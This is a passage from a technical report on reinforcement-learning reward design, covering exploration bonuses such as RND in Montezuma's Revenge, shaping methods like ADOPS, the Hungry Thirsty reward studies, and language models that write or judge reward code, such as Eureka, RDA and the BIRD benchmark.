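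Random network distillation (RND), introduced by Burda and colleagues, gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. It uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second trains on the screens the agent visits to predict those numbers. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. The numbers are arbitrary, but the second network can match them only on screens like those it has seen, so the bonus is high in an unfamiliar room and falls with each visit.

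Burda and colleagues also changed how the bonus enters the return. An ordinary return ends when the game ends, so an agent that loses its last life exploring a new room would also lose all future bonuses. They let the bonus return continue across games but kept the task return within one game, since otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat. This requires a separate value function for each kind of reward, which also allows different discount factors. The best combination was 0.999 for the task and 0.99 for the bonus. An agent trained on the bonus alone still found more than half of the rooms.

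An agent trained on both the game's reward and the random network distillation (RND) exploration bonus averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge after about two billion frames, compared with a human average of 4,753. The same learning algorithm scored 2,497 without a bonus, and 400 with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation.

### Where Montezuma's Revenge stands now

The highest recent scores come from a method that does not reward agents for novelty. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of the game in parallel, taking almost random actions in each for a few steps at a time. When a copy loses a life, the program reloads it from the saved state of the copy with the highest score, breaking ties in favour of the state with the largest RND error. In a second phase, they turn the best recordings into a policy by training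 an agent from near the end of a recording, then from earlier and earlier points.

| Method | Average score | Use of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts | 3,700 | Bonus |
| RND | 8,152 | Bonus |
| MEME | 9,429 | Bonus |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | Search from saved states |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | Search from saved states |

The search failed when Mhammedi and Cohan removed the RND error, so novelty still matters, but it serves as a tie-breaker rather than a reward. The scores are not strictly comparable because the methods used different numbers of frames and different amounts of randomness in the game. The search also needs a simulator that can save and reload any state, which rules out most physical robots. The designers had to treat one situation as a lost life to stop the search from exploiting a newly discovered bug in the game.

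The game is still hard for an agent that must learn from a single run of experience without reloading. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, averaged 4,187 after 200 million frames, just below the human score. In their comparison, DreamerV3 averaged 1,829 and two standard agents scored 40 or less. None of these agents got a positive score in Pitfall!, another game with very rare rewards.

Wayfarer also keeps novelty out of the task reward. It learns a few numbers that change slowly as the agent moves through the game and, for each number, trains one skill to raise it and another to lower it. These skills tend to carry the agent between distant parts of the game. A separate network, trained on the task reward alone, chooses between skills and ordinary actions, so the agent can ignore a skill that turns out to be useless.

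### The screen that stays unpredictable

An agent that earns a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation can keep watching a television showing static forever, because static is unpredictable and the error never falls. Tossing a fair coin has the same effect. The best prediction is a 0.5 probability of heads, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, however many tosses the agent has seen.

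Burda and colleagues found the same behaviour in Montezuma's Revenge, which contains no television. As is common in these tests, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent standing at the border between two rooms could not predict which room it would be in next. The agent rewarded for prediction errors ended up moving back and forth across such a border, which explains its score of 400.

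If the exploration bonus levels off well above zero while the number of different places visited stops growing, it isn't measuring novelty, because a novelty bonus would be falling by then. The total reward looks normal throughout, so the designer has to plot the bonus, the task metric and the number of places separately to see the problem.

RND avoids the coin problem because its target is a fixed, deterministic function of the screen. It is still partly vulnerable to static, because every pattern of static is a new input. Mhammedi and Cohan note that RND can go on treating random observations as novel.

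A more direct solution is to reward improvement in the predictions. For the coin, the error is 0.25 both before and after a toss, so the bonus is zero. Burda and colleagues thought such methods required too much computation to scale up. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to the idea and reports that its agent began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how far the agent gets in the game.

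The designer can also restrict novelty to what the agent controls. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, Lintunen and Machado found that the slowest-changing number their agent learned tracked the two slowest cars. After they also trained the network to identify which action the agent had taken, the number tracked the chicken instead.

### The bonus that outweighs the task

In the corridor with five cells, the best return from cell 0 is 0.729. If a noisy screen in cell 0 gives a bonus of b for every push against the wall, an agent that stays there forever earns b/(1 − 0.9) = 10b, which is better than walking to the goal when b exceeds 0.073. Raising γ to 0.99 lowers this threshold to just under 0.01. The screen's bonus never drops, whereas a count bonus of 0.1/√N would soon drop far enough for the agent to leave.

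An exploration bonus can change which policy is best because the total bonus depends on what the agent does. Potential-based shaping avoids this by shifting the return of every policy by the same amount.

RND agents show a milder version of this. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often began interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or slipping between laser gates. They suspect these moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

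When the exploration bonus is too large, the task score levels off or falls while the total training reward holds steady or rises, and most of that total is bonus. A simple test is to halve β, the weight on the bonus. If the task score improves, the bonus was too large.

### The bonus that fades too soon

A bonus can also shrink to almost nothing before the agent finds the goal. After 10,000 visits to every state it can reach, an agent with β = 0.1 earns a bonus of 0.001 per step. If the task reward is still zero, the agent has almost nothing left to learn from. The designer sees the bonus fall towards zero and the number of states visited level off, while the task score stays where it started.

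The bonus fades faster if a team runs more copies of the game at once, because the RND predictor trains on more screens between updates of the policy. Places then become familiar before the policy has learned to reach them reliably. Burda and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on only a sample of the data when they used more copies. They also divided the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns, to keep its scale steady. This rescaling can hide the decline, so the designer should plot the bonus before this step.

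Some goals require more foresight than a short-lived bonus can encourage. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent must save two keys and pass up the immediate reward for opening easier doors. The RND agent rarely found this strategy because the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward.

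### Repairs that protect the best policy

The oldest fix is to fade the bonus to zero on a schedule, as Behboudian and colleagues did with advice, so that only the task reward is left. Grant Forbes and others worked on a second fix, which puts the bonus into potential-based form. Their Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM) gives the agent bonuses during an episode and subtracts all of them on the last step. In the corridor, an agent that watched the noisy screen until time ran out would get a total bonus of zero, so walking to the goal would be best again.

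The subtraction that cancels an exploration bonus has to allow for discounting. If the agent receives a bonus of F on the first of N steps, the last step must subtract F/γ^(N−1). With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.1 means subtracting 0.27 at the end of a 100-step episode, but about 4 × 10¹⁸ at the end of a 4,500-step episode. The discounted sum is still exactly zero, but no neural network can learn from such large numbers.

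Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) shortens the delay. In the version the researchers tested, the agent pays back each bonus D steps later:

new bonus at step t = Fₜ − Fₜ₋D / γ^D.

Any bonuses the agent still holds are taken back when the episode ends. With D = 1, a bonus of 0.1 leads to a deduction of 0.101 one step later, so the deductions stay small. But the agent keeps each bonus for only one step, so it has little reason to make a long trip to a new room.

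Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, propose a method called ADOPS that never asks for the bonus back. It changes a bonus only when that bonus would reverse a judgement about the task. The method keeps separate value estimates for the task and for the bonus, as RND does, and compares two totals:

total for the action = Q_task(s, a) + F + γV_bonus(s′)

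total for the state = V_task(s) + V_bonus(s).

If the action is worse for the task than the agent's current policy but its total is at least as high as the state's, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action's total is just below the state's. If the action is at least as good for the task but its total is below the state's, ADOPS raises the bonus until the totals are equal. Otherwise, ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged.

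Suppose a state is worth 1.0 for the task and 0.5 in bonuses, a total of 1.5. Turning into a side room is worth 0.8 for the task, gives a bonus of 0.3 and leads to later bonuses worth 0.6. The total of 1.7 exceeds the state's 1.5, so ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus to slightly under 0.1. If the later bonuses were worth only 0.2, the total would be 1.3, and the agent would keep the full 0.3. The agent can therefore earn more bonus for some actions than for others over the long run, which potential-based forms do not allow. The proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that the learner doesn't settle on a policy that changing a single action would improve.

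Forbes and colleagues tested all of these methods in Montezuma's Revenge, using RND for the bonus. They ran plain RND, fading and every version of ADOPS 20 times each, each GRM variant 10 times, and each PBIM variant once.

- PBIM never scored. Its agents almost immediately settled on standing still.
- GRM did best with D = 1 but ended significantly below plain RND (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031 for its two variants).
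- Fading, with the bonus reaching zero halfway through training, did well at first. The score then dropped as the bonus ran out, and it never recovered.
- All versions of ADOPS ended above plain RND on average. The best was one that phased the corrections in gradually, because the value estimates are poor early in training (p = 0.038 against plain RND).

The case against the older repairs is convincing, at least for long episodes. The advantage of ADOPS over plain RND is less certain. A p-value of 0.038 is weak evidence when any of three versions could have come out ahead, and the test covers only one game. Forbes and colleagues also suspect that the standard RND bonus is too large. Their reasons are that the faded version did well while its bonus was shrinking and that ADOPS learned faster when its initial bonus was halved. They did not test plain RND with half the bonus, which might achieve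 part of the gain with no extra work.

### Novelty bonuses for language models

A language model trained on mathematics problems with checked answers can settle on a few lines of reasoning and stop trying others. Novelty bonuses are meant to prevent this, but counting is even less practical than in Atari games because almost every written solution is unique. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists substitutes that researchers have tried, including rewarding uncertainty in the model's choice of words, applying RND to whole solutions, and measuring how much solutions differ in meaning or in the model's internal activations.

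*Count Counts* (2025) returns to visit counts, estimating them with a method called CFN. Each time a state comes up, the program gives it a random label of +1 or −1, and a network learns to predict the label. The network's best prediction is the average of the state's labels so far. After N visits, the square of that average has an expected value of 1/N, so the size of the network's output indicates how often the state has come up, without a density model.

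*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) avoids the extra network. It takes a vector h that describes a solution from the model's own activations and uses what is known as an elliptical bonus,

√(hᵀΛ⁻¹h),

where Λ is a small multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of hhᵀ over earlier solutions. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that earlier solutions rarely took. If every solution had its own separate direction, the formula would reduce to almost exactly 1/√N.

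Much recent work is about keeping such a bonus from outweighing correctness. *CDE* (2025) gives the model a bonus for solutions to which it assigns low probability, but caps the bonus at |r|/κ, where r is the task reward and κ is a constant. If a wrong answer scores −1 and κ is 3, its total reward with the bonus is at most −0.67. If wrong answers score 0, they get no bonus.

*ExTra* (2026) gives a bonus only to correct solutions, based on how much they differ from earlier ones. GRPO normalizes each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and *ExTra* adds the bonus after this step. If four of eight answers are correct, normalization gives each correct one +1 and each wrong one −1. Adding a novelty bonus of 1 to one correct answer before normalization would lower the other three from +1 to about +0.54. Adding it afterwards leaves them at +1 and gives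 the novel answer +2.

Rewarding novelty only among correct answers is safe, but it can't help the model find its first correct answer, and finding a first success was the purpose of the bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. *ExTra* therefore restarts the model from partial solutions when no answer in the group solves a problem. This resembles the search from saved states, which Mhammedi and Cohan point out is well suited to language models because restoring a state only means restoring the text so far.

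To find out whether such a bonus works, the designer should measure accuracy with one attempt per problem and with several. Suppose one model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, so its accuracy is 60% however many attempts it gets. Another always solves 50%, and solves a further 30% with probability 0.2 per attempt. Its accuracy is 56% with one attempt and 75% with eight. The second model is worse for a user who reads a single answer, but it is a better starting point for further training because it sometimes receives rewards on problems the first model never solves.

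## Fitting the reward to the learning algorithm

Progress rewards and exploration bonuses help because real agents have limited time to learn. With unlimited time and exploration, an agent could train on the task metric alone, provided the metric can serve as a reward. Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward for an agent with a limited lifetime and found that it differed from the metric, even though the metric was simple and they knew it exactly.

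### An agent that has to drink before it can eat

The test environment, Hungry Thirsty, is a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Walls block some routes. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, but only if the agent isn't thirsty. Drinking stops its thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 on each step. The metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking helps only by making it possible to eat.

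Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst, and gave each Q-learning agent 75,000 steps. This reward did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent never gets a positive reward for drinking, but a drink immediately makes its reward 0.04 higher on every hungry step until thirst returns, for a total gain of up to about 0.4. If the reward ignored thirst, the agent would have to drink, walk to the food and eat before it had any sign that drinking was useful. Q-learning would then need many more trips to pass this information back to the water, one state at a time.

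Every reward that outperformed the best thirst-blind one penalised thirst, and results peaked at a difference of 0.04. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more often, but they made this so attractive that the agent ate too little. (The 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry looks odd. It hardly matters, because the agent is in that state only when thirst returns during a meal.)

The agent did very poorly when its reward was the metric itself, a positive number when it was not hungry and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues suspect that this was because the reward had no penalties. The agent's estimates start near zero, so a small penalty makes actions it has tried look worse than untried ones and pushes it to explore.

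In another of their experiments, the agent has to open boxes to get food, but the boxes contain food only in the second half of its 20,000-step lifetime. The best of 54,000 reward functions usually gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step, but −0.01 when a box was half open. Agents trained with this function learned to open boxes while the boxes were still empty, and they ate at almost their full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with a reward based only on hunger had to start learning to open boxes at that point.

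### Good for one learner, bad for another

If the best reward depends on the learner, a reward tuned for one learner may fail with another. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit when it beats an alternative in the learning contexts used for tuning but loses to it across a wider range of contexts. Their survey suggests this could easily happen, since nearly all of the 24 practitioners had relied on trial and error, and 15 had started from a reward that someone else had written, possibly for a different algorithm.

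They measured the problem in a version of Hungry Thirsty with 200-step episodes. They gave each of the four states one of nine values between −1 and 1, then removed the rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. For each reward, they trained ten Q-learning agents in each of several settings and counted the steps without hunger over all 2,000 training episodes, so an agent scored well only if it learned quickly.

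They then ranked the rewards in each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the opposite order. They compared algorithms using 107 rewards written by human experts. PPO, A2C and DDQN are common neural-network algorithms. PPO and A2C adjust the policy directly, while DDQN learns Q values.

| Settings compared | Rewards | τ |
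|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A τ of 0.12 means that two settings agree on the order of about 56% of pairs, when tossing a coin would give 50%.

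The discount factor can cause this. Suppose a reward is written as four numbers, for hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. With the reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], agents averaged about 99,000 steps without hunger when γ = 0.99 but only 10,000 when γ = 0.5. A hungry agent loses 0.05 more per step after a drink, and the food is at least five steps away. With γ = 0.5, even an endless meal that starts five steps from now is worth only about 0.03, which is too little to make up for the loss from drinking.

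The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] did the opposite, with about 13,000 at γ = 0.99 and 94,000 at γ = 0.8. This is probably because endless hunger has a value of −100 at γ = 0.99 but only −5 at γ = 0.8. Estimates that start near zero take much longer to fall to −100 than to −5, and until they do, the agent keeps switching to whichever action it has tried least.

Some rewards did transfer to other discount factors. The reward that won the initial search at γ = 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], averaged about 98,000 at γ = 0.99, 107,000 at γ = 0.8 and 101,000 at γ = 0.5 over 1,000 further runs per setting. The reward that won the search at γ = 0.8 averaged only 88,000 at that setting. But when the learning rate rose from 0.05 to 0.25, the first reward's average fell to 54,000, while the winner for that learning rate averaged 77,000.

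These reruns also show that ten runs per reward are too few to find the best of 5,196 reliably. The noise from so few runs pushes rank correlations towards zero, so the settings probably agree somewhat more than the table indicates. The algorithm comparisons have a similar weakness. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] initially scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a possible million. In 30 further runs the gap narrowed but was still very large, at roughly 139,000 against 15,000.

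For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the metric itself, which had served Singh and colleagues' Q-learning agents so badly.

### Thirty experts on a small grid

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could in an hour. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. The first 12 struggled, so the other 18 got a four-by-four grid. Every available algorithm could learn from the metric, but 97% of participants shaped the reward.

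The researchers then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy under the metric did. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. This means 53% of the experts had written a reward that did not encode the task.

One of these rewards was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. An agent that stays at the water and drinks earns about 0.5 per step. By a rough calculation, an agent that walks back and forth to eat averages 0.62 per step when food and water are three steps apart, as in the easiest layout of the small grid. In the hardest layout they are nine steps apart, and on 61% of trips the agent gets thirsty again before it reaches the food. Its average drops to about 0.39, so the best policy is to stay at the water.

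Booth and colleagues trace most such mistakes to how the experts chose their numbers. Of the experts, 83% rated how good each state was and turned the ratings into rewards. Being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both, so it seemed to deserve a higher and often positive reward. But the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and it can collect this one on every step it stays in that state. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards add up. One of them, who chose [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], had remarked that an agent with a positive reward in this state would rather collect it at the water than look for food. It is safer to calculate what the agent would earn per step by staying in each state forever, and compare this with what it would earn by doing the task.

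The study also found overfit rewards from 15 (68%) of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfit if another reward the same person had tried beat it by at least 20,000 steps, or 2% of all steps, with any one of PPO, A2C and DDQN. A stricter measure, which averages over the three algorithms, gave 11 of 24 (46%). Neither measure takes into account whether the submitted reward was better in the expert's own setup, so some of these experts may just have picked a worse reward.

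These results come from one small grid with a known metric, four algorithms and rewards made of four numbers. The percentages may be quite different for a robot. But the mistake of rating states one at a time doesn't depend on the grid, and designers have more chances to make it when a reward has twenty terms.

### The size of the rewards

One expert tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The proportions changed a little, but the most obvious difference is that the largest reward grew a hundredfold.

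If an agent keeps its Q values in a table that starts at zero, multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies every estimate by 100 but doesn't change the agent's choices. A neural network is more sensitive to the scale of rewards. For example, suppose a tiny network outputs the product of two weights, both starting at 1, and each training step changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the other weight. With a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, both weights rise to 1.1 and the output rises from 1 to 1.21. With a target of 200, the error is 199, so both weights jump to 20.9 and the output overshoots to 437, then reaches about 225,000 on the next step. With a learning rate of 0.001, the same network settles at 200.

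Larger rewards can also reduce exploration. PPO and A2C include a term that favours varied choices, with a weight of 0.01 in Booth and colleagues' standard settings. If the rewards grow a hundredfold and the weight stays the same, that term may be too small relative to the rewards to keep the agent exploring.

Engineers often control reward size by clipping, which replaces rewards above 1 with 1 and rewards below −1 with −1. This can change the task. For example, it turns [−5, 15, 5, 100] into [−1, 1, 1, 1], so staying at the water becomes as good as eating. Dividing by 100 instead gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which keeps the proportions and therefore the best policy.

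Another method is to normalise rewards during training with a running average and standard deviation. Subtracting the average is risky when the agent can affect the length of the episode. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent finishes, the average is −1, and subtracting it leaves a reward of 0 per step and no reason to finish. Dividing by the standard deviation is safer, but the divisor changes during training. Suppose an agent receives a shaping reward of 0.5 when the divisor is 1, then −0.5 when the divisor is 2. Ignoring discounting, the two should cancel, but the agent keeps a net reward of 0.25. Bahrpeyma warns that normalising the combined reward can alter the balance between task reward and shaping. He suggests monitoring the two separately and, where appropriate, normalising them that way too.

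### How far ahead the agent looks

A common rule of thumb is that an agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99, five for 0.8 and two for 0.5. In the six-by-six grid, food and water can be 16 steps apart. At γ = 0.8, a meal 16 steps away is discounted to less than 3% of its value, so the agent needs some reward that comes sooner after it drinks.

The metric counts all 200 steps of an episode equally, but even with γ = 0.99 the last step has only 14% of the weight of the first. To give a reward k steps away a weight of f, the designer sets γ = f^(1/k). A weight of one half after 200 steps requires γ ≈ 0.9965. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9965 also raises the value of earning 1 per step forever from 100 to nearly 290, so a network has to predict larger numbers and the learning rate may need another adjustment. Whenever γ changes, the designer should recheck that the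 best policy under the reward still does the task.

### Experience with outdated rewards

Many algorithms, including DDQN, save past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Each step normally keeps its original reward, so after a hundred visits to a state, the agent may still be learning from the count bonus of its first visit, which was ten times as large as the current one. The simplest fix is to store the task reward separately and recalculate the bonus each time the algorithm reuses the step.

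When potentials change during training, a shaping reward that mixes old and new values can penalize progress. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a step led from a state with potential 0.5 to one with potential 0.6. The shaping reward was 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04. By the time the algorithm reuses the step, the potentials have dropped to 0.2 and 0.3. Recalculating both gives 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.07, which is a valid shaping reward for the current potential. If the program updates only the second potential, it gets 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.23, which penalizes the same step.

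Keeping both old potentials preserves the original reward exactly but fills the buffer with rewards from many different potentials. Recalculating both makes the buffer consistent, but every update of the potential then changes all the stored rewards. As one compromise, Bahrpeyma suggests holding the potential fixed for a while and emptying the buffer whenever the potential changes, which wastes some experience. He found no controlled study comparing these options. PPO and A2C normally discard their data after each round of updates, so they mostly avoid this problem, though a fast-changing potential can still destabilise them.

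### Turning failures into successes

Replay also lets the agent learn from sparse rewards without shaping. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced this method, called hindsight experience replay, in 2017. It works for tasks where the agent's goal is to reach some state and that goal is part of its input.

Suppose a robot has to push a cube to a marker and earns a reward of 1 only if it succeeds. It pushes the cube to a spot 30 cm to the left of the marker, so every reward in the episode is 0. The program saves the episode along with a copy in which the goal is the spot where the cube ended up, so the last step in the copy earns 1. The agent learns something from this copy about pushing cubes to a particular place, and a neural network can generalize this to nearby places until the robot can push the cube to the marker.

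The learning algorithm must be able to use experience from a policy that was pursuing a different goal, which Q-learning methods can do and standard PPO cannot. The program must also recalculate every reward that depends on the goal. If the designer has added a progress reward based on distance to the marker, the copy must use the distance to the new spot instead.

Hindsight relabelling would not help with the 20 hidden choices from the start of this report, because the agent isn't told which pattern to find. It also teaches the robot little about pushing until the robot touches the cube, because until then the relabelled goal is always the cube's starting position, and any action that leaves the cube alone achieves it. Relabelling can also overstate how well an action works. If a loose grip occasionally drops the cube into a bowl, the program gives the goal "in the bowl" only to episodes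 where this happened, so a loose grip looks like a reliable way to get it there.

### Planners that need a slope

Some controllers use a model to predict what will happen over the next second or two and choose actions that raise the predicted reward. If such a controller improves its actions by following the slope of the reward, it needs a smooth reward term. A term such as [cube within 2 cm of the marker] gives it no slope to follow, because the term is flat everywhere except at the edge. The drop at 50 km in the balloon reward has the same problem.

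One option is exp(−(d/w)²), where d is the distance to the marker and w sets the width. At a distance of 10 cm, a width of 2 cm gives a reward of about 10⁻¹¹, and the curve is practically flat. A width of 10 cm gives 0.37 and a clear slope. The wide term is less precise near the marker, so designers can sum a wide term and a narrow one.

Other planners try many random sequences of actions and keep the best. They don't need a slope, but if no sequence reaches the marker within the planning time, every sequence scores 0. In the middle of an episode, potential-based shaping helps because its γ^N Φ(s_N) term makes a short-sighted planner favour plans that end in a promising state. The same term causes trouble when an episode ends.

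### Tuning and comparing

Because these settings interact, settling the reward first and tuning the algorithm afterwards is risky. Singh and colleagues tried several learning rates and amounts of exploration for every reward and kept the best result. Booth and colleagues suggest that automated methods which fix the reward before optimising other choices may do worse than methods which search both together. A joint search needs many training runs, since testing five rewards with four settings each and three runs per setting already takes 60. If that is too many, the designer can at least test the two or three best rewards with a few learning rates and discount factors.

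Comparing algorithms on a single reward can rank them wrongly. Suppose algorithm A succeeds in 80% of episodes with a reward tuned for it, and algorithm B succeeds in 50% with the same reward. With a reward tuned for B, A might succeed in 60% and B in 85%. A looks far better in the first comparison, but B is slightly better when each uses the reward tuned for it. Researchers can make a similar mistake when they remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it matters. Performance may fall only because they tuned the reward with that component in place.

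Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining the reward twice, once as a statement of the task and once as a setting of the algorithm. Each algorithm can then have its own training reward, as long as the algorithms are compared on the task metric and get similar tuning budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares methods that write rewards automatically in this way, giving them the same amount of policy training and scoring the results on the same benchmarks. Although returns under different rewards aren't comparable, 6 of the 24 practitioners in the survey had judged their rewards partly by plotting the return from a reward they were still changing.

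A published result should include the full reward with its weights, any clipping or normalisation, the discount factor, and how many rewards the designers tried before choosing this one.

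## Having language models write the reward or score the behaviour

Designers usually find a reward by trial and error, and a language model can take over part of that work in two ways. It can write reward code, a short program that computes the reward from quantities in the simulator, such as the distance from a gripper to a button. Or it can score the behaviour directly, returning a number based on a transcript or camera images.

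Reward code takes almost no compute to run, and an engineer can read it to find a faulty term. But it can only use what the simulator measures. Having a language model score the behaviour also works when no variable captures the goal, such as giving a helpful answer, but each score requires a call to a large model. At one second per call, scoring a million steps would take more than 11 days. Designers therefore tend to score only finished episodes, or train a small network to imitate the large model's judgements.

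### Writing, training and revising

Most methods that write reward code repeat the same loop:

1. A language model reads the task description and some information about the environment, and writes several candidate rewards.
2. A program checks that each candidate runs and returns finite numbers.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate.
4. The method measures how well each policy does the task.
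5. It keeps the best candidate and sends the results to the language model, which writes the next batch.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of this loop for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, and all eight passed the checks. After a million training steps on each reward, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of episodes and the worst in none. The method kept the best reward and gave the language model a summary of how that reward's terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training. The model then revised the code.

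Some methods try to reject bad rewards before training. CARD stores episodes from earlier rounds and trains on a new reward only if it ranks the successful episodes above the failed ones. This check would have rejected the cube reward that gave more for drifting in and out of range than for completing the hold, provided that a drifting episode was already stored. A looser check may reject nothing, as happened when the benchmark tested whether each reward gave an expert's episodes more than a random policy's and none of about 600 candidates failed.

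### From LEARN to Eureka

In an early attempt to get rewards from instructions by scoring behaviour, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) trained a network called LEARN to estimate whether an agent's recent actions matched a written instruction. They used the estimate as a shaping reward in Montezuma's Revenge. With the same amount of experience, agents given this reward completed their tasks 60% more often on average than agents without it. However, LEARN first had to learn from game clips that people had described in words.

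By 2023, language models could write working programs, so this extra training was no longer necessary. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had a model write reward code from an instruction and a Python outline of the environment. On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, policies trained with this code matched or beat policies trained with expert-written rewards in success rate and learning speed. A person could also watch the trained robot and comment, and the model would revise the code.

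*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the revisions as well. Its rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. But each search trained policies on 80 candidate rewards, in five rounds of 16, and used the task metric to choose among them, while the human reward was fixed. The result is good evidence for searching with a metric, but weaker evidence on whether a language model's first attempt is better than an expert's.

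### Letting a model watch the robot

Eureka's language model receives only numbers, which can be similar whether a humanoid pushes a package to its destination or throws it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The paper's method, RDA, first splits the instruction into subtasks. After training, the vision-language model processes recordings of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the scores. RDA keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise it.

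In one run, the humanoid was supposed to push a package with both hands but leaned its torso against it. The model gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and identified the problem. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand's value is 0.9 and the right's is 0.1, their average is 0.5, but the new factor is 0.1, so pushing with one hand earns very little.

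Early in the search, the package reached its goal in every test episode, but the policy scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. By the end, the policy scored 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward on the same task.

| Reward | Instruction-following, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Instruction-following, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
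| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Human-written dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

On the humanoid tasks, RDA succeeded in 42% of episodes, slightly less often than Eureka. In tests on one task from each group, watching the recordings produced most of the improvement, raising instruction-following from 0.35 to 0.82.

The scores for following instructions deserve some caution because GPT-4.1 assigned them, and GPT-5 had judged the recordings during RDA's search. If the two models make the same errors, part of RDA's lead is an artefact, since Eureka never optimised for a model's judgements. RDA also has trouble when the reward for one subtask discourages the next. In a basketball task, the rewards for catching the ball kept the robot from trying to throw it.

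### Six methods on equal terms

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because each group used its own tasks, language model and amount of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that expresses 14 methods as settings of one program, and tests six of them on 21 tasks from four suites: Meta-World (robot-arm tasks), MuJoCo (simple bodies that hop, swim or balance), Assistax (a robot that helps a simulated patient with things like eating) and HumanoidBench (here, walking and crawling). Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search had five rounds of eight candidate rewards, and each candidate got a million training steps, or 20 million on Assistax.

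The best method overall was REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of rewards and adds a new reward to a population only if it does at least as well as that population's average. It came first on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. None of the other methods consistently outperformed the rest, even though some are elaborate, such as one that explores revisions as a branching tree. CARD ran on only two suites and used about a tenth of the training steps. It did worse, but by less than the difference in training would suggest.

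Equal budgets also meant scaling some methods down. Eureka normally tries 16 candidates per round, and the tree search normally runs for 11 rounds. The ranking therefore applies to searches of 40 policies. Even at that size, a search on HumanoidBench took about 24 GPU-hours on average.

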